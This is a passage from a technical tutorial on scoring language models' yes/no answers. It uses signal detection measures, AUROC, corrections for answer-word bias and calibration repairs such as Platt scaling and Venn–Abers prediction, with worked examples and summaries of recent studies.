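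Unequal spreads do occur in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Cacioli scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, so the score measured confidence in an answer the model had written, not a preference for "True". The spread was larger for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. Cacioli suggests that correct answers include both well-known facts and lucky borderline cases, while wrong answers cluster in between.

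When the spreads are unequal, the usual divisor for d′ is the square root of the average of the two variances. In the invented example, this gives a d′ of 1.26, with an AUROC of 0.81. Estimates of d′ depend on how well the normal model fits. Cacioli concluded that Mistral 7B separated right from wrong answers better than Llama 3 8B, with fitted sensitivities of 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama. But Llama had the higher AUROC, 0.773 against 0.713, and AUROC does not assume any shape for the distributions. Grouping the scores differently also lowered Mistral's sensitivity to about 1.5. AUROC is therefore the safer basis for comparing the two models here.

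### Sensitivity and criterion from answers alone

When a service returns only the answer, researchers can still estimate sensitivity with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements. A "True" answer to a true item is a hit, and a "True" answer to a false item is a false alarm. With H and F for the two rates and z for the inverse of Φ, the formulas are

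d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion c is the threshold at which the answer switches, measured from the midpoint m in units of the spread σ. For a model that answers "True" when its gap exceeds zero, c = −m/σ. A negative c means the model is biased toward answering "True". In the running example, c is −5.

These formulas fail when a model gives the same answer to nearly every item, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of "True" answers and 1 to each class total. With 100 true and 100 false items, the model in the running example would probably answer "True" 200 times. Both corrected rates would then be 0.995, and the estimate of d′ would be 0, even though the gaps separate true from false items with a d′ of 2.

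Accuracy can fail to distinguish sensitivity from criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to call an external tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes), at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so the two models need opposite corrections.

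Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer reveals such biases. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no prompts, asking, for instance, whether "Savir might be at the party" implies that he probably will be. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible. They measured each model's competence floor, which is the lower of its accuracy on items whose answer is "Yes" and its accuracy on items whose answer is "No". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5.

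The table shows four of the models. The values of d′ and c follow from the two accuracies. They are rough, because the accuracies combine many wordings.

| Model | Accuracy, "Yes" items | Accuracy, "No" items | Floor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
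| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "Yes" to nearly everything, which shows in its floor of 0.10 but not in its overall accuracy of 54.8%. However, a higher floor doesn't always mean that a model distinguishes true items from false ones better. Gemma 3 12B has a floor just above 0.5 and Granite 3.2 8B has one far below that, but Granite's answers distinguish the items better. With the best threshold, Granite would reach a balanced accuracy of about 63%, compared with 53% for Gemma 3 12B. A low floor shows that a model's answers are unreliable as they stand, but d′ is needed to tell whether a different threshold would help.

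### What each pattern supports

Four invented models illustrate how the same summary can hide different situations. All have normal gaps and a balanced test set.

| Model | μ1 | μ0 | σ | d′ | AUROC | Accuracy, threshold at 0 | Accuracy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 50% | 84% |
| Strong preference, little information | 5.1 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 50% | 54% |
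| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.08 | 16% | 50% |
| Calibrated | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |

A large separation with a large offset, as in the running example, supports the claim that the gap contains information about truth and that the model's threshold is in the wrong place, but it does not show why. The offset depends on both the model and the prompt. Laubrock found that swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16, and that stating the share of AI-written texts also mainly affected the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals, counting refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms.

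A lean toward one answer can also reflect a preference for the word itself. Dong and colleagues scored how strongly the facts in each question favoured using a tool, then found the score at which a model answered "Yes" half the time. Most models required too much evidence before answering "Yes". The researchers then reversed the question, asking for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant using it. A model that simply prefers "No" looks reluctant to use the tool in the original wording and eager in the reversed one, while a model that is really reluctant looks so in both. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the reluctance was almost entirely a preference for "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers accounted for that preference.

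When the separation is small and |g| is large, the model strongly favours an answer for reasons that have little to do with truth. In the second row of the table, a gap of 6 gives a raw P(True) of 0.998, but the correct log-odds are only 0.2, a probability of 0.55. The average |g| is 5 in this row, as in the running example, and only about 2.3 for the calibrated model. A large gap is therefore evidence of knowledge only when gaps of that size are much more common among true items than among false ones. A small separation does not prove that the model lacks the information, since a different prompt or an internal probe may still recover it.

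Separation is reversed when false items tend to have higher gaps than true ones. An offset cannot cause this, and moving the threshold cannot fix it, because neither changes the order of the gaps. The gap still contains information, but with the wrong sign. One simple cause is a bug that swaps the labels or the answer tokens.

Laubrock found real reversals, such as a d′ of −1.30 (an AUROC of about 0.18) for post-trained Qwen3-8B on newspaper texts when the model was queried with its chat template. Its preference for "AI" was usually stronger for human texts than for AI texts. The answers alone would often not have revealed such a reversal, because in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. On short chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, which can work for other kinds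 of text but was misleading here because the AI messages had a more verbal style.

A model may also interpret the question differently from the researcher. Hasan and colleagues compared negations such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", the second of which can sound like a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with the first wording to 17.5% with the second. Its reported accuracy and share of "Yes" answers imply that it answered "Yes" on 54% of the items where "Yes" was right, with either wording. Where "No" was right, it answered "Yes" on about 12% of items with the first wording and 96% with the second, so the separation between the two groups of items changed sign.

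Below-chance accuracy alone would not have established this reversal. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 29.2% on questions beginning "Does it not follow that...?", but "No" was the right answer to 11 of every 15 such questions, so a model that always said "Yes" would have scored 27%.

### Separation with another cause

Even a large separation in the right direction may be unrelated to the question, as experiments on concept injection show. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The correct answer is "Yes" on trials with an injection and "No" on trials without one, so the separation is how much the injection raises the gap between "Yes" and "No".

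Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without an injection, the gap averaged −3.96. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19, and after subtracting the baseline, the researchers could score the model as detecting 97.3% of injections. But the same injection raised the gap by 3.22 on unrelated questions whose answer is "No", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases differed by 0.01 on average. The injection made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" to any question, so the apparent detection was a change of offset.

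The result was different for a question that the model could not answer correctly through a general shift. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this only when the concept was injected in early layers.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used similar controls on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found more than a general shift toward "yes". They injected a concept vector into an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. On factual control questions with clear answers, it changed that probability by less than 0.2 percentage points.

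That control is weaker than it looks, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change when the logit gap changes. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 in the log-odds. The same increase would raise the probability of "yes" on a factual question by less than 0.2 percentage points if that probability started below about 1 in 40,000. Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing logit gaps.

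Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test because they started near 50%, where an increase of 4.4 in the logit gap would have added about 49 points. The injection moved them by at most 8 points. However, questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the question about the injection.

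The researchers therefore also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the best prompt, intermediate layers identified "programming" in 99.9% of trials and "death" in 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". A greater tendency to say "yes" cannot explain those successes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can report some interventions on its hidden states, but leave open whether it monitors those states in any stronger sense.

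## Bias towards one answer and how to remove it

The concept injections raised the gap between "Yes" and "No" even on unrelated questions. In ordinary prompts, the answer words, their printed order and any worked examples can have the same effect. Each can add a similar amount to every gap, which changes the offset but not the separation. Subtracting that amount removes the bias, but estimating it is harder because a high average gap can also mean that most of the items are true.

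### What pushes every gap the same way

A model may prefer one answer word whatever the input. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) had five models classify sentences from a few labelled examples, and varied the words that stood for the two classes. Three of the five were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. With eight examples that alternated between the classes, all five models answered "circle" almost every time when the labels were "circle" and "square", but used "strong" and "weak" about equally often. With "true" and "false" as labels, the share of "true" answers ranged from 0% to 96%.

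The frequency of the answer words in ordinary text predicts the bias poorly. Where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the bias favored the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The model's logit gap without any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 cases.

The order of the examples can reverse that direction. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 8B answered "ancient" 98% of the time when examples of the two classes alternated, but mostly "modern" when the same examples were grouped by class. Laubrock's experiment with swapped options showed that the printed order of the answer options matters too.

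Another possible cause is a tendency to agree. People often answer "yes" regardless of the question, which psychologists usually attribute to social pressure. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open models from four families for the same bias. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards "yes" on questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. On questions about short everyday situations, three of the four leaned towards "no", so these models had no general tendency to agree.

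### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

An excess of "yes" answers could come from a preference for the word "yes", for the option printed first, or for affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. It used about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning Huang requested. The main analysis used 18 of the dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule.

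Huang asked each question in two forms that differed by one word: "Do you APPROVE" the greater-good action, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when "yes" means favouring it, and p₋ the same probability when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If a model answers "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and to the second 10% of the time, p₊ is 0.4 and p₋ is 0.9. The stance is 0.3 in favour of the action, and the bias is −0.5, towards "no".

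Huang then repeated both questions with "no" printed before "yes". The word term is half the sum of the two bias values, and the position term is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.48 with "no" first. The word term is therefore −0.70, towards "no", and the position term is −0.21, towards the option printed last.

The word term still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming. To isolate the preference for affirming, Huang replaced the words with letters ("A" for yes, "B" for no) and tested all eight combinations of question (the original or its opposite), letter meaning and letter order. A consistent model affirms exactly half the time across these versions, because it affirms one question as often as it denies its opposite. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning affirmed 71% of the time, which is a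 verdict term of +0.42 on Huang's scale from −1 to +1.

The table shows six configurations. The stance and verdict terms come from the versions with letters, and a positive stance favours the greater-good action.

| Model and reasoning setting | Bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 | −0.29 |
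| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.83 |

All 23 configurations had at least one term whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable because the program could parse all the answers in only 43% of that model's matched sets of yes/no questions.

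Huang concludes that the usual test, which reverses the question and compares the answers, misses Luna's bias towards affirming. But that bias should also produce extra "yes" answers to both plain questions, and Luna gave none. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancels the bias towards affirming, or the bias towards affirming appears only with substitute labels.

The size of each term also depends on how the question is worded, so a measured value applies only to that model with that wording. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions about opposite actions, Luna's verdict term fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29.

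Reasoning reduced some of the bias terms. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's overall bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. At high reasoning effort, Luna's verdict term fell to about +0.22, but its overall bias hardly changed.

A small bias in the table can also occur because the model's probabilities on these dilemmas were close to 0 or 1. Huang modelled the two probabilities as σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ is the model's stance as measured by separate numerical ratings, m is the strength of the bias and s sets how sharply the answer switches. This makes the bias a constant m/s on the log-odds scale. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted bias towards "no" was 1.2. A shift of 1.2 in each direction separates p₊ from p₋ by 0.54 when the log-odds without the bias are 0, but by only 0.02 when they are 5. Gemini's log-odds were near 0 on just three of the 18 dilemmas, so most of its bias did not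 show in the probabilities. This is a reason to estimate bias from logit gaps where they are available.

### The corrections as formulas

Most corrections subtract a reference value r from the gap g and count the answer as "True" if the result, g′ = g − r, is positive. Guo and Yuan point out that several published methods differ only in how they choose r.

**Contextual calibration**, from 2021, estimates the bias with inputs that have no content. The program keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the item with "N/A", a mask symbol or nothing at all. It averages the probability of each answer over these inputs, giving W(True) and W(False), and sets

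r = log(W(True) / W(False))

This takes about three extra prompts and no other items or labels. It assumes that the bias on an empty item equals the bias on a real one.

**Batch centring** uses the items themselves. The program runs a batch of n unlabelled items and sets

r = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The median can replace the mean. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) counts a label as chosen when its probability exceeds its median over the dataset. Both versions assume that half of the items are true.

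**RBCorr** makes sure of that balance. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, draw a calibration sample with equal numbers of items from each class, average the log-probability of each answer over the sample, and subtract these averages on all other items. With two answers, this amounts to

r = (mean gap on true items + mean gap on false items) / 2

which is an estimate of the midpoint m from the previous section. The method needs labels only to balance the sample. About 100 items were enough, and samples of 500 or 1,000 improved accuracy only slightly more. Fitting a slope as well as an intercept would make fuller use of the labels.

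**Swapping and averaging** needs no labels and no other items, but at least doubles the number of prompts. The program asks about the same item twice, with the bias pointing in opposite directions, and measures both gaps towards the conclusion that the statement is true:

g′ = (g₁ + g₂) / 2

If the two gaps are g₁ = t + a and g₂ = t − a, where a is the bias, their average is t. Swapping the printed order cancels only the preference for a position, and exchanging the meanings of "A" and "B" cancels only the preference for a letter. Cancelling a preference for "yes" or for affirming requires reversing the question. Models may handle the reversed wording less well, as Hasan and colleagues showed with negated questions.

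We can illustrate the methods by adding a bias of 3 to every gap in the six-statement AUROC example. The gaps then have a mean of 2.97 and a median of 3.05. Suppose also that content-free inputs give "True" an average probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.4, so that r = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

| Statement | Label | Gap | Content-free | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agadir in Morocco | 1 | 5.0 | 4.59 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
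| Riga in Latvia | 1 | 4.2 | 3.79 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Dortmund in Germany | 1 | 2.6 | 2.19 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Riga in Estonia | 0 | 3.5 | 3.09 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Bissau in Congo | 0 | 2.0 | 1.59 | −0.97 | −1.05 |
| Paris in Australia | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | −2.47 | −2.55 |
| Correct answers | | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The correction based on content-free inputs removes too little of the bias here, so the model still answers "True" every time. The other two corrections restore the original four correct answers. With a balanced calibration sample that has the same class means, RBCorr would also have an r of 2.97.

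For swapping, suppose we ask the model whether the Agadir statement is false, and the log-odds of "Yes" are 1.0. "Yes" now means the statement is false, so the gap towards "true" is −1.0. The average of 5.0 and −1.0 is 2.0, which is the gap before the bias was added.

Another option is to avoid fixed answers. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and the median correlation between the resulting stances and the numerical ratings was 0.87. This method removes the answer words from the model's reply, so the logit gap between them can no longer be used.

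### What subtracting a constant cannot do

Subtracting a constant preserves the order of the gaps, so the AUROC is 8/9 in all four columns of the table above. Only the answers to items with gaps between 0 and r change.

A reversed ranking therefore stays reversed for any value of r. Changing the sign of every gap would fix it, but you need labelled items to show that the sign is wrong.

Wrongly labelled examples in a prompt can cause errors that the median correction doesn't remove, because they push each item towards its own wrong answer instead of pushing all items the same way. Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, examples with systematically swapped labels. Even after the median correction, its accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 classification tasks, compared with 65.5% when the examples were labelled correctly.

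Swapping can raise or lower AUROC, because the amount it removes can differ between items. The same is true of a variant that subtracts the gap measured for each item with a prompt without examples.

Batch centring has a further weakness. If a share π of the items is true, the mean gap is

πμ1 + (1 − π)μ0 = m + (π − ½)(μ1 − μ0)

On a balanced set, the second term is zero and the mean equals the midpoint. On a set with 90% true items, the mean lies above the midpoint by 40% of the separation, so centring removes evidence of truth along with the bias.

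The calibrated model from the previous section, with means of 2 and −2 and a spread of 2, has no bias to remove, and its accuracy is 84%. If 90% of the items are true, the mean gap is 1.6. After centring on this mean, the model classifies 96% of the false items correctly but only 58% of the true ones, and its overall accuracy falls to 62%. Centring on the median does no better, because it forces half of the answers to be "False", so even a perfect ranking would score only 60%.

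A researcher who knows that 90% of the items are true can set the threshold at the tenth percentile of the gaps instead. RBCorr avoids the problem because its calibration sample is balanced even when the test set is not.

### How well the corrections work

Guo and Yuan compared the unlabelled methods on 45 combinations of model and label words in which the model gave nearly every item the same label. Contextual calibration reasonably balanced the answers in 16 combinations, and subtracting the gap each item had in a prompt without examples did so in 4. Batch centring balanced the answers in all 45, but raised accuracy well above chance in only 36. In the other nine, the centred gaps contained no usable information about the items.

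When the labels were "true" and "false", contextual calibration repaired none of the collapsed models. The content-free gap was often much smaller than the bias on real items. Among the most severe cases, the correction never worked when the content-free gap was less than 55% of the mean gap, and it worked in four of five when the ratio was at least 80%.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, using ten balanced datasets. Bias fell and accuracy rose or held steady for nearly all models, with the largest gains among the smaller Gemma and Llama models. Only on the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B did they compare RBCorr with contextual calibration and batch centring. The table gives the change in accuracy on the yes/no tasks, in percentage points.

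| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch centring | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruct | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension | Instruct | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
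| Properties of things | Instruct | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday situations | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Everyday situations | Instruct | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The base model gained far more than the instruction-tuned one, which was usually less biased to begin with. On two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, RBCorr added 3.7 to 9.9 points, though contextual calibration added more for the base model on one of them (11.7 against 5.4). On four groups of MMLU questions, RBCorr and batch centring changed accuracy by less than 1 point, while contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

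RBCorr and batch centring performed similarly because all the test sets were balanced, so both methods subtracted nearly the same value. This result therefore provides little evidence about how they compare on unbalanced sets, where RBCorr should have its main advantage.

### When a correction carries over

A correction estimated under one prompt usually fails under another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied the values of r from one setting in another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between prompts succeeded, as did 10% between models of the same family and 22% between datasets of the same question type. On average, a correction from another prompt left accuracy unchanged and made the bias slightly worse.

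Transfer is more plausible when the bias comes from a strong preference for a word. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, the preference for "circle" over "square" persisted under every arrangement of the examples, so a correction would at least have had the right sign. With "ancient" and "modern", regrouping the examples reversed the bias, and the old correction would have made it worse. Since one prompt is not enough to tell which case applies, it is safer to estimate r again whenever the instructions, examples or answer words change.

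Corrections for commercial models can also go out of date. Huang measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, seven weeks apart, under the same model name and with reasoning off. The effect of printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the difference between the "approve" and "oppose" versions stayed at −0.273. The first estimate is imprecise because it comes from 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons showed a similar decline.

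## Checking and repairing calibration

Moving the threshold can correct a model's answers without making its probabilities accurate. To check the probabilities, a researcher needs labelled items and must first decide which event the probability should predict, because the same gaps can be well calibrated for one event and badly for another.

### Truth or correctness

The logit gap gives P(True), which can be used to estimate the probability that the statement is true. The larger of P(True) and 1 − P(True) can be used to estimate the probability that the model's own answer is correct.

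Suppose a model gives 50 statements a gap of 1.39 and another 50 a gap of −1.39, so that P(True) is 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Thirty of the statements in the first group are true, and none of those in the second are.

| Event | Items | Stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The statement is true | 50 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
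| The model's answer is correct | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These probabilities are perfectly calibrated as forecasts of correctness, even though they are 20 percentage points too high as forecasts of truth. The model is biased towards "True", so it is overconfident when it answers "True" and underconfident when it answers "False". These errors cancel when the items are pooled by correctness, so a check on correctness alone can miss an offset.

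Some studies measure calibration on more than one kind of event. Kadavath and colleagues included the probability of every answer option in their calibration charts, but counted only the most probable option when calculating calibration error for multiple-choice questions.

When a model evaluates its own earlier answer to an open question, the statement is "the proposed answer is correct", and the label records whether that answer was right. P(True) is then the predicted probability that the earlier answer is correct, even when it is below 0.5 and the model classifies the answer as incorrect.

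### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher groups items with similar probabilities into bins. Each bin becomes a point, with its average probability on the horizontal axis and its share of true items on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

The pattern of errors in a reliability diagram suggests their cause. If the model leans towards "True", the points lie below the diagonal across the whole range. If its gaps are too large in both directions, the points lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left.

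Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin b contains n_b of the n items, with an average probability p̄_b and a share of true items ȳ_b, then

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Here is the calculation for ten invented items in five bins of equal width.

| Bin | P(True) | Labels | Average probability | Share true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
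| 0–0.2 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

ECE = (2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.205

ECE depends heavily on how the items are binned. The same ten items have an ECE of 0.145 with two equal-width bins, 0.275 with ten, and 0.175 with five bins of two items each.

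Wide bins can make the ECE too small, because probabilities that are too high cancel out others in the same bin that are too low. Narrow bins hold fewer items each, so chance differences between the predicted probability and the observed share can make the ECE too large. In a perfectly calibrated bin with a probability of 0.7, the observed share differs from 0.7 by about 0.12 on average if the bin holds 10 items, by 0.04 if it holds 100 and by 0.01 if it holds 1,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a sizeable ECE on a small test set.

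More items justify more bins. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of items, which is about 15 for 3,270 questions. Many other studies use ten bins whatever the sample size. Two ECE values are comparable only if the bins, the event and the sample size are similar.

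An ECE also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the items with replacement, recomputes the ECE, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several items come from the same question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions instead of single items, because errors on items from the same question are related. The interval describes sampling noise but does not remove the upward bias from bins with few items.

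Two histograms of the logit gap, one for true items and one for false items, show three things that the ECE does not: whether the gaps have an offset, whether the classes overlap, and whether nearly all the items fall in one bin.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless

A method can have a low ECE without being able to distinguish true statements from false ones. Four of the ten items in the table are true, so assigning all ten a probability of 0.4 would give an ECE of 0.

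The Brier score and the log loss penalise such a forecast. Both compare the probability p of each item with its label y:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Lower Brier scores and log losses are better. For the ten items, the Brier score is 0.123 and the log loss is 0.387, compared with 0.240 and 0.673 for the constant forecast of 0.4. For reference, a constant forecast of 0.5 on a balanced set has a Brier score of 0.25.

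The two measures differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. If a false statement has a P(True) of 0.999, its squared error is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 6.9, and log loss has no maximum. A single false statement with a P(True) of exactly 1 makes the log loss for the whole dataset infinite.

Each measure also splits into a part for calibration and a part for information. Let c be the true frequency among all items that receive the probability p. For a very large sample, the Brier score is

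average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first term is zero if the probabilities are calibrated. The second is small if the score sorts items into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false. A repair that maps different gaps to different probabilities can reduce only the first term, because it doesn't change the groups.

### What each repair can change

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same positive number T and uses σ(g/T) as the new probability. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. Since a gap of zero still gives 0.5, temperature scaling never changes an answer and cannot correct an offset.

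An intercept-only repair adds a constant b to every gap, giving σ(g + b). This can move the threshold but doesn't change the differences between gaps. The corrections for answer bias in the previous section have this form, though most of them estimate the constant without labels.

Platt scaling fits both a slope a and an intercept b by minimising the log loss on labelled items. The new probability is σ(ag + b), where g is the gap. This is ordinary logistic regression with the gap as its only input.

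The invented model from earlier shows what these repairs can achieve. Its gap g has a mean of 6 on true items and 4 on false items, with a spread of 1 in each class. Half of its items are true, but its average P(True) is 0.98, so its ECE is about 0.48. The correct log-odds are 2(g − 5), as derived earlier, so Platt scaling gives 2g − 10 with enough data. The table assumes a very large sample and narrow bins, and each repair minimises the log loss.

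| Repair | New probability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | σ(g) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.02 | 50% |
| Temperature | σ(g/13.3) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Intercept only | σ(g − 5) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 84% |
| Platt scaling | σ(2g − 10) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 84% |
| Constant forecast | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 50% |

The best temperature, 13, does barely better than the constant forecast. It converts a gap of 4 to a probability of 0.57 and a gap of 6 to 0.61, so false statements still get probabilities above 0.5. Once the offset is removed, the gaps need to be twice as far apart, whereas a temperature of 13 moves them closer together.

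Choosing the temperature by ECE instead of log loss can make the probabilities less useful. As T grows, every probability approaches 0.5, which is also the share of true items here. All items end up in the same bin, and the measured ECE falls to nearly zero even though the probabilities barely distinguish true items from false ones. This is a good reason to fit repairs with log loss or the Brier score.

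Platt scaling assumes that the correct log-odds are a linear function of the gap. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher gap never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled items by gap, starts with their labels (0 or 1) as probabilities, and averages neighbouring groups wherever the share of true items falls as the gap rises. In the ten-item example, the labels in order of increasing gap are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the sixth and seventh are out of order, so both receive 0.5 and the other items keep their labels.

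This flexibility requires more data. Based on three items, the fitted function gives a probability of exactly 1 to any new item with a P(True) of 0.85 or more. One false statement in that range would make the log loss infinite. Isotonic regression also creates ties, so it can change the AUROC slightly. It can follow the curve that arises when the two classes have unequal spreads, but it can only fit a flat line where that curve turns back upwards at low gaps.

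Neither a temperature nor isotonic regression can repair a reversed ranking. Platt scaling can, because its slope may be negative.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Isotonic regression doesn't show how much evidence supports a probability. Venn–Abers prediction indicates this with a pair of probabilities, obtained by fitting the regression twice for each new item. The first fit includes the new item with the label 0 and yields p₀. The second includes it with the label 1 and yields p₁. One of the labels must be right, and the probability from the fit with that label is calibrated in theory, provided that the new item and the labelled items come from the same source in no particular order. Since the correct label is unknown, p₀ and p₁ serve as lower and upper estimates.

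Take a new item with a P(True) of 0.97, higher than any of the ten. Labelled 0, it breaks the order and is averaged with the three true items below it, so p₀ = 3/4. Labelled 1, it fits the order, so p₁ = 1. A single probability can be obtained with the formula

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which gives 1/1.25 = 0.80 instead of the 1.00 from isotonic regression. For a new item at 0.70, where the labels are mixed, the pair is 0.33 and 0.67, and the combined probability is 0.50. With thousands of labelled items, the two estimates usually lie close together.

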